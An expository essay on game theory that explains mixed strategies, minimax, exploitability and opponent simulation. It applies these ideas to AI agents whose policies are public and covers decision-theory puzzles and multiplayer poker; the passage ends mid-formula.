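# Equilibrium play and private randomness as defenses for agents with known policies

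## Mixed strategies, minimax and what an opponent can know

Equilibrium play with private randomness is a defense for an agent whose opponents know its policy, the rule that turns its situation into an action. The policy may be public because the agent runs on a language model that anyone can download. Opponents could exploit this knowledge in a contest where one side's gain is the other side's loss. The defense has three parts. The policy specifies odds rather than an action, the odds are chosen so that knowing them doesn't help an opponent, and the result of each random draw stays secret until the opponent has committed to a move. The idea and most of the terms for describing when it works come from game theory.

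### Games, payoffs and strategies

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A participant's payoff is the number that measures its result. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, give matching pennies as a classical example. Two players each show one side of a coin without seeing the other's choice beforehand. If the sides match, player 1 takes both coins; otherwise, player 2 does. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

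| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. Player 2's payoff in such a game is always player 1's with the sign reversed. Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, with three actions instead of two, so its table can list player 1's payoffs alone.

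| | Player 2 plays rock | Player 2 plays paper | Player 2 plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Player 1 plays scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation. In a single round of either game, it is just a choice of action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as "heads with probability 0.6, tails with probability 0.4". The draw is the action a player gets by sampling from that distribution. Because the payoff now depends on chance, players compare strategies by expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

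A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the two players choose, the losing player would win by switching. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both to play each action with probability one third.

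Against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal odds, every strategy has an expected payoff of zero, so a player has no incentive to mix. The equilibrium still requires both players to mix equally, because if one plays heads more often than tails, the other has a reply with a positive expected payoff.

### Guarantees and the minimax theorem

Suppose player 1 in matching pennies shows heads with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 against an opponent who shows heads, and 1 − 2*p* against one who shows tails. One of these is negative unless *p* = 1/2, so the worst case is −|2*p* − 1|. Choosing *p* = 1/2 maximizes this worst case and guarantees an expected payoff of 0. A strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff is called a maximin strategy. It suits a player who wants to assume nothing about the opponent, not even that the opponent is rational.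 In a two-player zero-sum game, the amount it guarantees is the value of the game, which is zero for both matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.

Exploitability is what a best-responding opponent earns against a fixed strategy beyond the value of the game. A player who shows heads 60 percent of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 per round. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues assembled 43 programs that play rock-paper-scissors. One of the simplest plays 20 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 60 percent scissors no matter what happens. The best response is to play rock every time, which wins 60 percent of the rounds and loses 20 percent, so the program's exploitability is 0.4 per round, or 400 points over a match of 1,000 rounds. A program that always plays rock has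 an exploitability of 1 per round, the highest possible.

The optimal odds need not be even, and the value of a game need not be zero. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a betting game in which a hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. A chooser then picks a hand and keeps its contents. If both must use pure strategies, the chooser can't guarantee herself anything, since either hand may be empty, and the hider can guarantee only that he loses no more than one coin. Within those bounds, the result depends on who outguesses the other. If the chooser instead picks the left hand with probability 2/3, she expects 2/3 of a coin wherever the coins are: 2/3 × 1 if he used the left hand, 1/3 × 2 if he used the right. If the hider uses his left hand with probability 2/3, he expects to lose 2/3 of a coin whichever hand she picks. Randomizing therefore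 makes the most she can guarantee on average equal to the least he can hold her to, so the game's value is 2/3 of a coin.

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, establishes that mixed strategies close the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. There is always a number *V* such that one player has a mixed strategy that earns at least *V* in expectation, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a mixed strategy that concedes at most *V*. Write *A* for the table of player 1's payoffs, and *x* and *y* for the two players' lists of probabilities, so that *xᵀAy* is player 1's expected payoff. Then

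$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{T} A y \;=\; V \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{T} A y .$$

On the left-hand side, player 1 announces its odds first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply. On the right-hand side, player 2 announces first. The equality means that a player with the right odds does no worse by announcing them first, though one would ordinarily expect that to be a disadvantage. Karlin and Peres state that the guarantee holds even if each player's strategy is known to the other.

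John Nash introduced his equilibrium more than two decades later. Shoham and Leyton-Brown derive from the minimax theorem that, in a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each is a maximin strategy. In these games, "maximin play", "minimax play" and "equilibrium play" therefore mean the same thing.

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs how von Neumann reached the theorem. He first supposed, against the rules of the game, that player 2 knew which action player 1 had chosen, and asked what player 1 could still secure. With pure strategies, the amounts the two players can secure may differ, so he had each player choose a list of probabilities instead of an action. The player then draws a numbered slip from an urn filled in those proportions, and an opponent may know the proportions without knowing which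 slip was drawn.

### The policy, the history and the draw

Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain the maximin strategy similarly. A player commits to its odds, and the opponents, who see the odds but not the action, choose the replies that harm it most. "The opponent knows how I play" can therefore mean three things. The opponent may know the policy, which in a single round of rock-paper-scissors is the three probabilities; the history of play, which is both sides' past moves; or the current draw, which is the action the agent is about to take.

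*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) names two of these powers. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals an agent's probabilities but not its draw, while pure-strategy simulation reveals the draw itself. The paper's example is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, using an internal random number generator to choose each action with probability 1/3. An opponent who knows these probabilities gains nothing from them, because rock, paper and scissors each win, tie and lose a third of the time, for an expected payoff of zero. If the opponent can instead predict the generator's output, it wins every round.

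They also describe a case in which the robot's owner does the randomizing and then sends one of three robots, each of which can play only rock, only paper, or only scissors. Before inspecting the robot, an opponent still faces odds of one third for each action. But an opponent who inspects it learns its action, even if inspection reveals only the robot's policy. The randomizing has to happen after the opponent's last inspection, or somewhere the opponent cannot inspect.

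The history of play is a weaker kind of knowledge, but it is often all an opponent has in ordinary play. The programs that Lanctot and colleagues studied have access only to the moves made so far, so they can predict an opponent only by inferring its rule from those moves. This works against some rules. For example, one program always plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move, and anyone who notices the pattern can predict it from then on. But if an agent draws each move independently with equal odds, an opponent can estimate those odds very precisely from a million rounds and still can't predict the next move better than chance.

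Another program in the collection takes its moves from the digits of pi. The sequence has no pattern that a casual opponent would spot, and someone who saw only the past moves might treat them as random. But the program contains no secret, so anyone who has read it knows the draws as well as the policy and can compute every move in advance.

### How a language model produces an action

Software that uses a language model falls somewhere between the robot with the unpredictable generator and the program that recites pi, depending on how it makes its random choices.

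A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The software then turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

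$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where *τ* is a setting called the temperature. A toy example in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a model continue the words "The dog chased" with a vocabulary of three. The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "cat" climbs to 0.86 (the paper prints a looser 0.90), and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.50. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability and the model plays a pure strategy. Temperature therefore belongs to the policy. It changes the odds, and it does nothing to hide the draw.

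The draw comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. One simple method is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, "cat" covers 0 to 0.66, "ball" covers 0.66 to 0.90, and "car" covers the rest. If the generator produces 0.71, the next token is "ball". That token is added to the text, the model computes scores for the next one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

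Sampling from a language model is pseudorandom. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is a deterministic function of the model, the input text, the sampling procedure, the numerical details of the computation and the state of the random number generator. An opponent who has all of these, including the seed, can compute the output in advance, but one who lacks the seed and cannot guess or reconstruct it knows only the probability of each possible output.

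Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. The software samples each token of that reasoning, so chance can affect the choice before the answer itself is sampled. The reasoning may favor rock in one run and paper in another, and by the time the model answers, a single option may have nearly all the probability. The agent's overall probability of choosing each option is then an average over all the reasoning it might have written. Nobody can compute that average exactly, since even 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁹⁴ different sequences. But an opponent with its own copy of the model can estimate it by running the copy many times and counting the answers. Ten thousand runs estimate a probability near one third with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

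A public model reveals at least part of an agent's policy. Kovařík and colleagues observe that an AI agent's behavior, unlike a person's, follows from its code, so an opponent can read the code or run a copy in a simulation, though this takes some effort. The agent's instructions, memory and tools also affect the odds of each action, and its owner may keep these private. A cautious owner will still plan for an opponent who knows the whole policy and lacks only the result of the random draw that selects the agent's action.

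There are three views of what an agent with a known policy should do. The first is that it should play the equilibrium odds and keep its draws private. The reason, which *Best-Response Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2020) traces to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that opponents cannot find out an action that the player does not yet know. The second is that it should adapt to its opponents and profit from their mistakes, because the minimax solution is too defensive, as critics mentioned by Kjeldsen have complained. The third is that it can rely on private information instead of randomizing, because a fixed rule that responds to facts its opponents cannot see will look to them like a mixed strategy.

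## The case for equilibrium play with private random draws

The oldest argument for mixing, or choosing actions at random, is von Neumann and Morgenstern's point that opponents cannot find out an action the player doesn't yet know. Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, call this the "classical concealment role of mixing". An opponent who reasons perfectly about the player can work out only the probability of each action. Milchtaich explains that knowing equilibrium probabilities doesn't help the opponent, whose equilibrium strategy is already a best response to them.

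The argument is stronger for software than for people. Koller and Pfeffer's *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games* (1995) points out that opponents can sometimes read a game-playing program's code. Even when they can't, they can work out its strategy through intensive testing, because it always plays the same way. Neither method helps them against an optimal randomized strategy.

Equilibrium play with private random draws greatly reduces what the owner has to protect. To keep a policy secret, an owner must guard the model, its instructions and the record of its past play for as long as the agent is in use. A random draw needs to stay secret only until the opponent has committed to a move, and the next round uses a new one.

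### A worked example

Suppose the agent picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the table lists the agent's payoffs in a zero-sum game.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

If the opponent knows which row the agent will play, it can always choose the column that gives the agent a payoff of −1. If the agent instead plays row 1 with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 against column 1 and −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p* against column 2. The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the agent's worst-case payoff is highest where the two are equal, at *p* = 0.4, where both are 0.2.

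The agent can therefore publish "row 1 with probability 0.4, row 2 with probability 0.6" without lowering its expected payoff, which is 0.2 whether the opponent plays column 1, column 2, or any mixture of the two. The opponent can hold the agent to 0.2 by playing column 1 with probability 0.4, so 0.2 is the value of the game.

These odds are counterintuitive because the agent plays the row with the largest prize less than half the time. If it played that row with probability *p* = 0.6, it would earn 0.8 against column 1 but −0.2 against column 2, and an opponent who had read the policy would choose column 2. Playing each row half the time would guarantee only 0.

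An opponent who sees the draw answers row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1, so the agent gets −1 every time, whatever odds it uses. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent gains 200 on average if the opponent knows only its policy, but loses 1,000 if the opponent sees every draw. If the opponent sees a fraction *f* of the draws, the agent's expected payoff is 0.2 − 1.2*f* per round, so it only breaks even when the opponent sees one draw in six.

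If the opponent plays its equilibrium odds, both rows earn the agent 0.2, so it has no more incentive to mix than a player of matching pennies does. Milchtaich notes that this indifference has led some theorists to treat a mixed strategy as other people's belief about what a player will do rather than something the player carries out. Reny and Robson combine the two readings. In their model, each player thinks the opponent might find out its mixed strategy before moving, and players differ in how likely they think this is. They show that equilibria of this game approximate almost any equilibrium of the original, and that nearly every player in them strictly prefers the strategy it plays.

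In the example, even a small chance that the opponent has learned the policy can provide such a reason. Suppose that chance is 5 percent, and that otherwise the opponent plays its equilibrium odds. Always playing row 1 then earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.14 per round, while the 0.4 mix still earns 0.2. For an agent built on a model that anyone can download, the chance of discovery may be close to 100 percent, and always playing row 1 would then earn close to −1.

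### Finding the odds with a linear program

With more rows and columns, the same reasoning becomes a linear program, which is the problem of maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the probabilities of the two rows and *v* the payoff the agent can guarantee. The program for the example is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & v\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 2x_1 - x_2 \ge v\\
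& -x_1 + x_2 \ge v\\
& x_1 + x_2 = 1,\quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Each of the first two lines requires that the agent get at least *v* against one column. A larger game has one such line per column and one variable per row. The solution to this game is *x*₁ = 0.4, *x*₂ = 0.6 and *v* = 0.2. Adding 0.4 times the first constraint to 0.6 times the second shows that no other odds do better. The left-hand side becomes 0.2*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂, which is always 0.2 because the odds sum to 1, so *v* cannot exceed 0.2. The multipliers 0.4 and 0.6 are the opponent's equilibrium odds.

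The only input is the payoff table. The agent needs no data about its opponent and no theory of how the opponent thinks.

Games with several moves and hidden information need more care. Koller and Pfeffer use a tiny version of poker that the mathematician Harold Kuhn analyzed in 1950. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts in a dollar and receives one card. Player 1 bets another dollar or passes, then player 2 bets or passes. If player 1 passed and player 2 bet, player 1 can then bet or pass again. The higher card wins if both bet or both pass; otherwise the player who bet wins. If player 1 bet only when holding the 3, every bet would reveal the card. Kuhn showed that optimal play involves randomizing.

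A pure strategy for player 1 specifies one of two actions for each of three cards at each of two decision points, which makes 2⁶ = 64 strategies. Every additional situation with two choices doubles the number, so the payoff table soon becomes too large to write down. In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel solved this problem with a representation that grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, the diagram of all possible sequences of moves. Koller and Pfeffer built the method into a system called Gala, which ran efficiently on large examples of several games. Gala outputs the probability of each action at each decision point, and a player using these probabilities could publish them without losing anything, provided the random draws stay private.

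### What a simulation reveals

Kovařík and colleagues give exact definitions of the two powers introduced earlier, mixed-strategy and pure-strategy simulation. In their setup, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay a fee *c* to simulate it before she moves. Let *σ* be the robot's mixed strategy, *a* its action, *b* Alice's action and *u*(*b*, *a*) her payoff. Simulation then earns her

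$$
u_{\text{mixed}} = \max_b \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[u(b,a)\big] - c,
\qquad
u_{\text{pure}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\Big[\max_b u(b,a)\Big] - c .
$$

The formulas differ only in the order of averaging and choosing the best reply. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice picks the one reply that is best on average against the robot's odds. With pure-strategy simulation, she picks the best reply to each draw, and the results are then averaged. Kovařík and colleagues clarify in the version published in 2025 that both kinds of simulation apply to the same robots but produce different information.

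In the worked example, Alice is the opponent and the robot plays row 1 with probability 0.4. Her best expected payoff without simulating is −0.2. Mixed-strategy simulation gives her −0.2 − *c*, so she shouldn't pay anything for it. Pure-strategy simulation gives her 1 − *c*, so she should be willing to pay up to 1.2 per round, which is also what keeping the draw secret is worth to Bob.

The next table applies the definitions to the paper's rock-paper-scissors robots: Uniform-bot, which randomizes internally, and the three robots that each play only one move. It shows Alice's expected payoff from simulating, before subtracting the fee.

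| Bob's method | Alice learns the robot's odds | Alice learns the robot's draw |
|---|---|---|
| He sends Uniform-bot | 0 | 1 |
| He picks one of the three single-move robots at random | 1 | 1 |

The second method fails because Bob's draw is already part of the robot's policy when Alice looks.

Partial versions of this mistake also lower Bob's payoff. In the worked example, suppose Bob owns two robots, one that plays row 1 with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.6. He tosses a coin to choose between them, so the overall probability is still 0.4. If Alice learns the odds of the robot he sent, she can hold the first to −0.4 and the second to −0.2. Bob's average falls from 0.2 to −0.3, even though both robots still randomize and Alice never sees their draws. A company that trained several variants of an agent and deployed one at random would have the same problem if opponents could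 test the deployed copy.

Kovařík and colleagues note that if Bob and Alice are fully adversarial, Bob might withhold details of his robot or obscure its design to make it harder to simulate. In a zero-sum game, he doesn't need to do this if the robot chooses its actions at random with equilibrium probabilities and the draw stays private. But in their trust games, where both players could gain from working together, a draw that Alice can't foresee may hinder cooperation.

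### Predictors and the price of a coin

Philosophers have reached a similar question through puzzles about agents who face a nearly perfect predictor. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he predicts you will be, either Damascus or Aleppo, and you die if you go there.

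In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) consider an agent who uses causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about. The agent values its life at $1,000, and the trip to Aleppo costs $1. If the agent is sure it will stay in Damascus, it should expect Death there, so fleeing looks better. Once it is sure it will flee, staying looks better. An agent who starts out 90 percent confident of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so it becomes more inclined to flee. It then keeps revising both values until they are equal, at a 50.05 percent chance of staying. If the agent chooses by a mental coin with that bias, it has a mixed strategy but still dies, because the draw is not private and Death foresees how the coin will land.

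The philosopher Arif Ahmed added the private draw in "Dicing with Death" (2014). Someone offers to sell you a coin whose toss even Death cannot predict, although he can predict whether you will buy it. In Soares and Levinstein's version, travel is free and the coin costs $1. You are certain to die without the coin but survive half the time with it, so buying it has an expected value of $500 − $1 = $499.

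Buying the coin is nonetheless the wrong choice under causal decision theory. Let *d* be your probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 1,000*d* and staying is worth 1,000(1 − *d*). Whatever *d* is, one of these is at least 500, which is more than the 499 that buying is worth. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) reproduces Ahmed's original numbers, in which your life is worth 10 and the coin costs a small fee Δ. The coin is worth 5 − Δ, and one city always looks worth at least 5.

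The theories therefore disagree sharply about how much to pay for the coin. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the value of the outcomes they indicate. Choosing a city without the coin indicates death, so the coin is worth buying for any fee below $500. Under causal decision theory, you should pay nothing for it. Soares and Levinstein consider it clear that you should buy. They defend functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. Death predicts you by running something close to a copy of that procedure, so if it produced "Aleppo", he would be in Aleppo too, and only the coin can make his choice differ from yours. They concede that the theory still lacks a full account of what would be true if a procedure gave an output it doesn't actually give.

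Defenders of causal decision theory have several replies. Lu asks why anyone would pay to randomize when they could do it for free, by tossing a coin or just picking arbitrarily while undecided. He also doubts that the story is coherent, because if Death predicts you by simulating your deliberation, the simulation will end as your deliberation does, with neither city preferred, and Death cannot learn from it how you will break the tie.

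A 2017 blog post with the same title as Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death*, separates the cases by what Death can foresee. Survival is worth 10, and *d* here is the price of the coin. The table shows the average score of someone who follows each theory.

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how you break a tie | 5 | 5 − *d* |
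| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How you break a tie only | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the third row. The post contends that causal decision theory doesn't really endorse indecision in that case, because an undecided agent who knows that Death foresees the tie-break expects to die. No choice is stable under the theory, including buying the coin, although deciding to randomize is the best of the unstable options. The post also tests the intuition in favor of buying by replacing the fee with the loss of both arms. An agent confident of buying the coin on those terms would also believe that going straight to Aleppo offers an even chance of survival with both arms intact.

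Across all four rows, a player averages about 5 if it has a draw that Death cannot foresee and 0 if it doesn't. The theories differ over whether an agent should pay for such a draw after the prediction has been made. Lu illustrates why timing matters with two goalkeepers who each save 99 percent of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot and leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements up to the last moment, Lu and causal decision theory both recommend the gadget, which raises the chance of scoring to one half. If the goalkeeper settled on a side when the kicker stepped onto the pitch, Lu thinks the gadget would leave a scar and bring no benefit. He accepts that causal decision theorists would fare badly against Death if the story were coherent and they had no free way to randomize, but he blames the situation rather than the theory.

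The owner of an agent with a public policy is in the first kicker's position. Before opponents study the agent, the owner decides whether to build in a random draw, so the decision affects what they can predict. Causal decision theory then also recommends paying for the draw, as long as it costs less than it saves.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* presents a commercial version of the problem. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe her predictions are 75 percent accurate. At least one box must contain money, so a buyer who reasons causally always thinks one of them is at least 50 percent likely to hold $3, and so worth at least $1.50. But the box the buyer takes contains money only a quarter of the time, so the buyer loses 25 cents on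 average. The paper assumes that the buyer cannot randomize. If the buyer could choose a box by flipping a coin whose result the seller could not predict, it would find the $3 at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average.

### What the guarantee covers

The minimax guarantee applies to the agent's expected payoff in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. The agent's payoff table must be correct, and the opponent must choose its move without any information about the draw. The guarantee adds up over repeated rounds if the agent makes a new, independent draw each round.

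Individual results can be much worse than the expected payoff. In the worked example, the agent loses 60 percent of rounds against column 1 and 40 percent against column 2, though its average payoff is 0.2 per round against both. The opponent cannot lower this average but can choose how widely the results vary, since the standard deviation is about 1.47 per round against column 1 and 0.98 against column 2. After 100 rounds against column 1, the agent expects to be ahead by 20 but has about a 9 percent chance of being behind. After 1,000 rounds, that chance is roughly one in 100,000. The average is much less reassuring for an agent that plays once for high stakes or would be ruined by a short losing streak.

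A wrong payoff table can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose the prize in the top left cell is really 1, so that the game is matching pennies. The agent still plays row 1 with probability 0.4, so an opponent who knows the true payoffs chooses column 1, which gives the agent an expected payoff of −0.2. Playing each row with probability 0.5 would have guaranteed an expected payoff of 0.

Equilibrium play also doesn't guarantee a profit. In the worked example, the opponent loses 0.2 per round on average when both sides play their equilibrium strategies perfectly. The agent's equilibrium strategy also earns exactly 0.2 per round on average against an opponent who always plays column 1, although the agent could earn 2 per round against that opponent by always playing row 1.

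## Where the guarantee weakens: mixed interests and more than two players

The minimax guarantee depends on the fact that, in a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can earn more only by making the agent earn less. But a buyer and a seller can both profit from a deal, and in six-player poker, one player's loss may go to any of the other five. In games like these, opponents can sometimes exploit a Nash strategy, even when the game has only four outcomes.

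### Equilibrium play against maximin play

The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt studied a lopsided version of matching pennies in 2001. Foster (2026) gave the game to language models in *Do Language Models Mix?*. When the models reasoned before answering, they went for Row's largest prize almost every time, much as people do. In the version below, Row's prize for matching on Top and Left is 8, and the base prize is 1. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

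| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects 2 − *p* from Left and 1 + *p* from Right. In equilibrium these must be equal, so *p* = 1/2. Row's prize of 8 affects only Column's odds, because Column must play Left with probability 1/8 to make Row indifferent between Top and Bottom. Row's equilibrium payoff is 1.875 and Column's is 1.5.

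Row's maximin strategy depends only on Row's own payoffs. Row expects 1 + 7*p* against Left and 2 − *p* against Right. The guarantee is highest where these are equal, at *p* = 1/8, where Row expects 1.875 against either action. The maximin strategy therefore guarantees exactly what Row expects in equilibrium, but it mixes Row's actions with very different probabilities. The next table shows what each policy earns against each of Column's actions.

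| Row's policy | Column always plays Left | Column always plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (Top with probability 1/2) | Row 4.5, Column 1.5 | Row 1.5, Column 1.5 |
| Maximin (Top with probability 1/8) | Row 1.875, Column 1.875 | Row 1.875, Column 1.125 |

If Column always plays Right, the equilibrium player's payoff falls from 1.875 to 1.5, while Column still earns 1.5. The maximin player gets 1.875 whatever Column does, but if Column knows the maximin policy, it will always play Left and earn 1.875 instead of 1.5.

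"Unexploitable" therefore covers two properties, a floor under the agent's payoff and a ceiling on what an opponent can earn by studying the agent. These are equivalent in a two-player zero-sum game. In this game they differ, and Row can't fully achieve both, because only *p* = 1/8 guarantees Row 1.875 and only *p* = 1/2 holds Column to 1.5.

A public policy can even be an advantage in this game. Suppose Row publishes *p* = 0.49. If Column reads this and cares only about its own payoff, it will play Left, which gives it 1.51 rather than 1.49, and Row will earn 4.43. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower best-responds. But Row now relies on Column's self-interest. A spiteful or mistaken Column could play Right, which would lower its own payoff by only 0.02 and leave Row with 1.51.

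### An old dispute over which to play

*Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) starts from the general agreement that minimax play is satisfactory in two-person zero-sum games. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, reproduces its non-zero-sum example, which is the game above with Row's top prize lowered from 8 to 3 and every payoff then reduced by 1. Row's only equilibrium strategy is again to mix equally, for an expected payoff of 2/3. Playing Top with probability 1/3 guarantees the same 2/3 and is also a best response to Column's equilibrium strategy. Sorin sees no strong argument for Row's equilibrium strategy if the players meet only once.

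The two payoffs are equal because Column's equilibrium odds, which must make Row indifferent, are in these games also the odds a hostile Column would use to hold Row's payoff down. Row takes a risk by playing its equilibrium odds and gets nothing in return. Pruzhansky (2011) found conditions under which this equality holds more widely in games with a completely mixed equilibrium, where each player uses every action with positive probability. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) describes those conditions as fairly general.

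John Harsanyi held in 1966 that players should use their maximin strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler were less sure but also leaned toward maximin, and in 1985 Aumann wrote that it was "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Laboratory evidence does not resolve the question. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) reports that John Morgan and Martin Sefton found in 2002 that their subjects sometimes favored maximin and sometimes Nash.

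The case for maximin is fragile, however, because maximin play guards against every harm an opponent could do, including harm that would lower the opponent's own payoff. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, starts with a two-action game in which the players expect 3 and 4 in equilibrium and can guarantee the same amounts with maximin strategies. He then gives both players a third action, "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player gets 0 if they also use it and slightly less than 0 if they don't. Because the original actions no longer guarantee even 0, the maximin strategy for both players is now "trick", and both get 0. The original equilibrium still exists, since neither player would give up an expected 3 or 4 to get 0.

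Hargreaves Heap and Seven defend maximin differently, by showing that in some games two maximin players both earn strictly more than they would in any Nash equilibrium. This advantage survives small changes in the payoffs, provided one player has at least two actions and the other at least three. But the result compares a pair of maximin players with a pair of equilibrium players, and an agent with a public policy can't choose its opponents.

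Maximin is still easier for such an agent's owner to work out, because it requires only the agent's own payoffs and the linear program described earlier. Equilibrium play also requires the opponent's payoffs, and no known algorithm finds a mixed equilibrium efficiently in every two-player game.

### Several equilibria, several opponents

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria. If one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, each is playing an equilibrium strategy but gets 0, although either could have guaranteed an expected 1/2 by tossing a coin. Two-player zero-sum games never have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy for one player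 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

With three players, the problem appears even when the payoffs always add up to zero. In a three-player version of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. One equilibrium is for everyone to mix equally, which gives each player an expected payoff of 0. Another is for everyone to show heads, since a player who switched to tails would pay 2.

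Now suppose the agent mixes equally while both opponents show heads. All three are playing equilibrium strategies, but the agent is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. Its opponents needn't have agreed on anything; they may be two copies of a program that defaults to heads. If this continues, the agent can notice and show heads too.

The agent has no such remedy if its opponents collude by secretly tossing a coin and both showing the result. It then loses 1 per round on average, whatever it does. Its draws are still private and its odds are still an equilibrium strategy, but the opponents now share a private source of randomness too.

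Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the coordination problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spread around the ring, and there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and takes a place in it, they are unlikely to end up evenly spread. Facebook AI, which took part in the work, used the same game to explain how a player can lose with an exact equilibrium strategy.

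### Poker at a full table

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to consistently beat strong human players at six-player poker, rather than to satisfy any particular equilibrium concept. The program learned by playing against copies of itself and shifting probability toward actions that would have earned more. The average strategy from this procedure converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but convergence is not guaranteed with more players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that the procedure came close to equilibrium in one small three-player poker game but not in another, and argues that equilibrium strategies can still do well with several players.

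Carnegie Mellon University reported that Pluribus beat 13 professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, over 10,000 hands in which it faced five of them at a time. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. This is good evidence that a fixed, randomized strategy can hold up against several skilled people who each play for themselves, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much such a strategy could lose to a coalition.

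Pluribus computed in advance a coarse strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and searched for a finer one during play. In two-player zero-sum games, some methods for refining a blueprint provably never make it more exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, later proved the first such guarantee for three or more independent players, though it holds only under certain conditions.

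In their small example, the first player changes its action, and the three players' payoffs move from (0, 0, 0) to (0, −1, 1). The first player loses nothing, so it can't tell from its own payoff that the change caused a problem. But the second player has lost 1 to the third and can now gain by deviating.

Li and Huang measure a set of strategies by its gap, the most that any single player could gain by deviating alone. For a refinement by player *i*, they prove that

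$$
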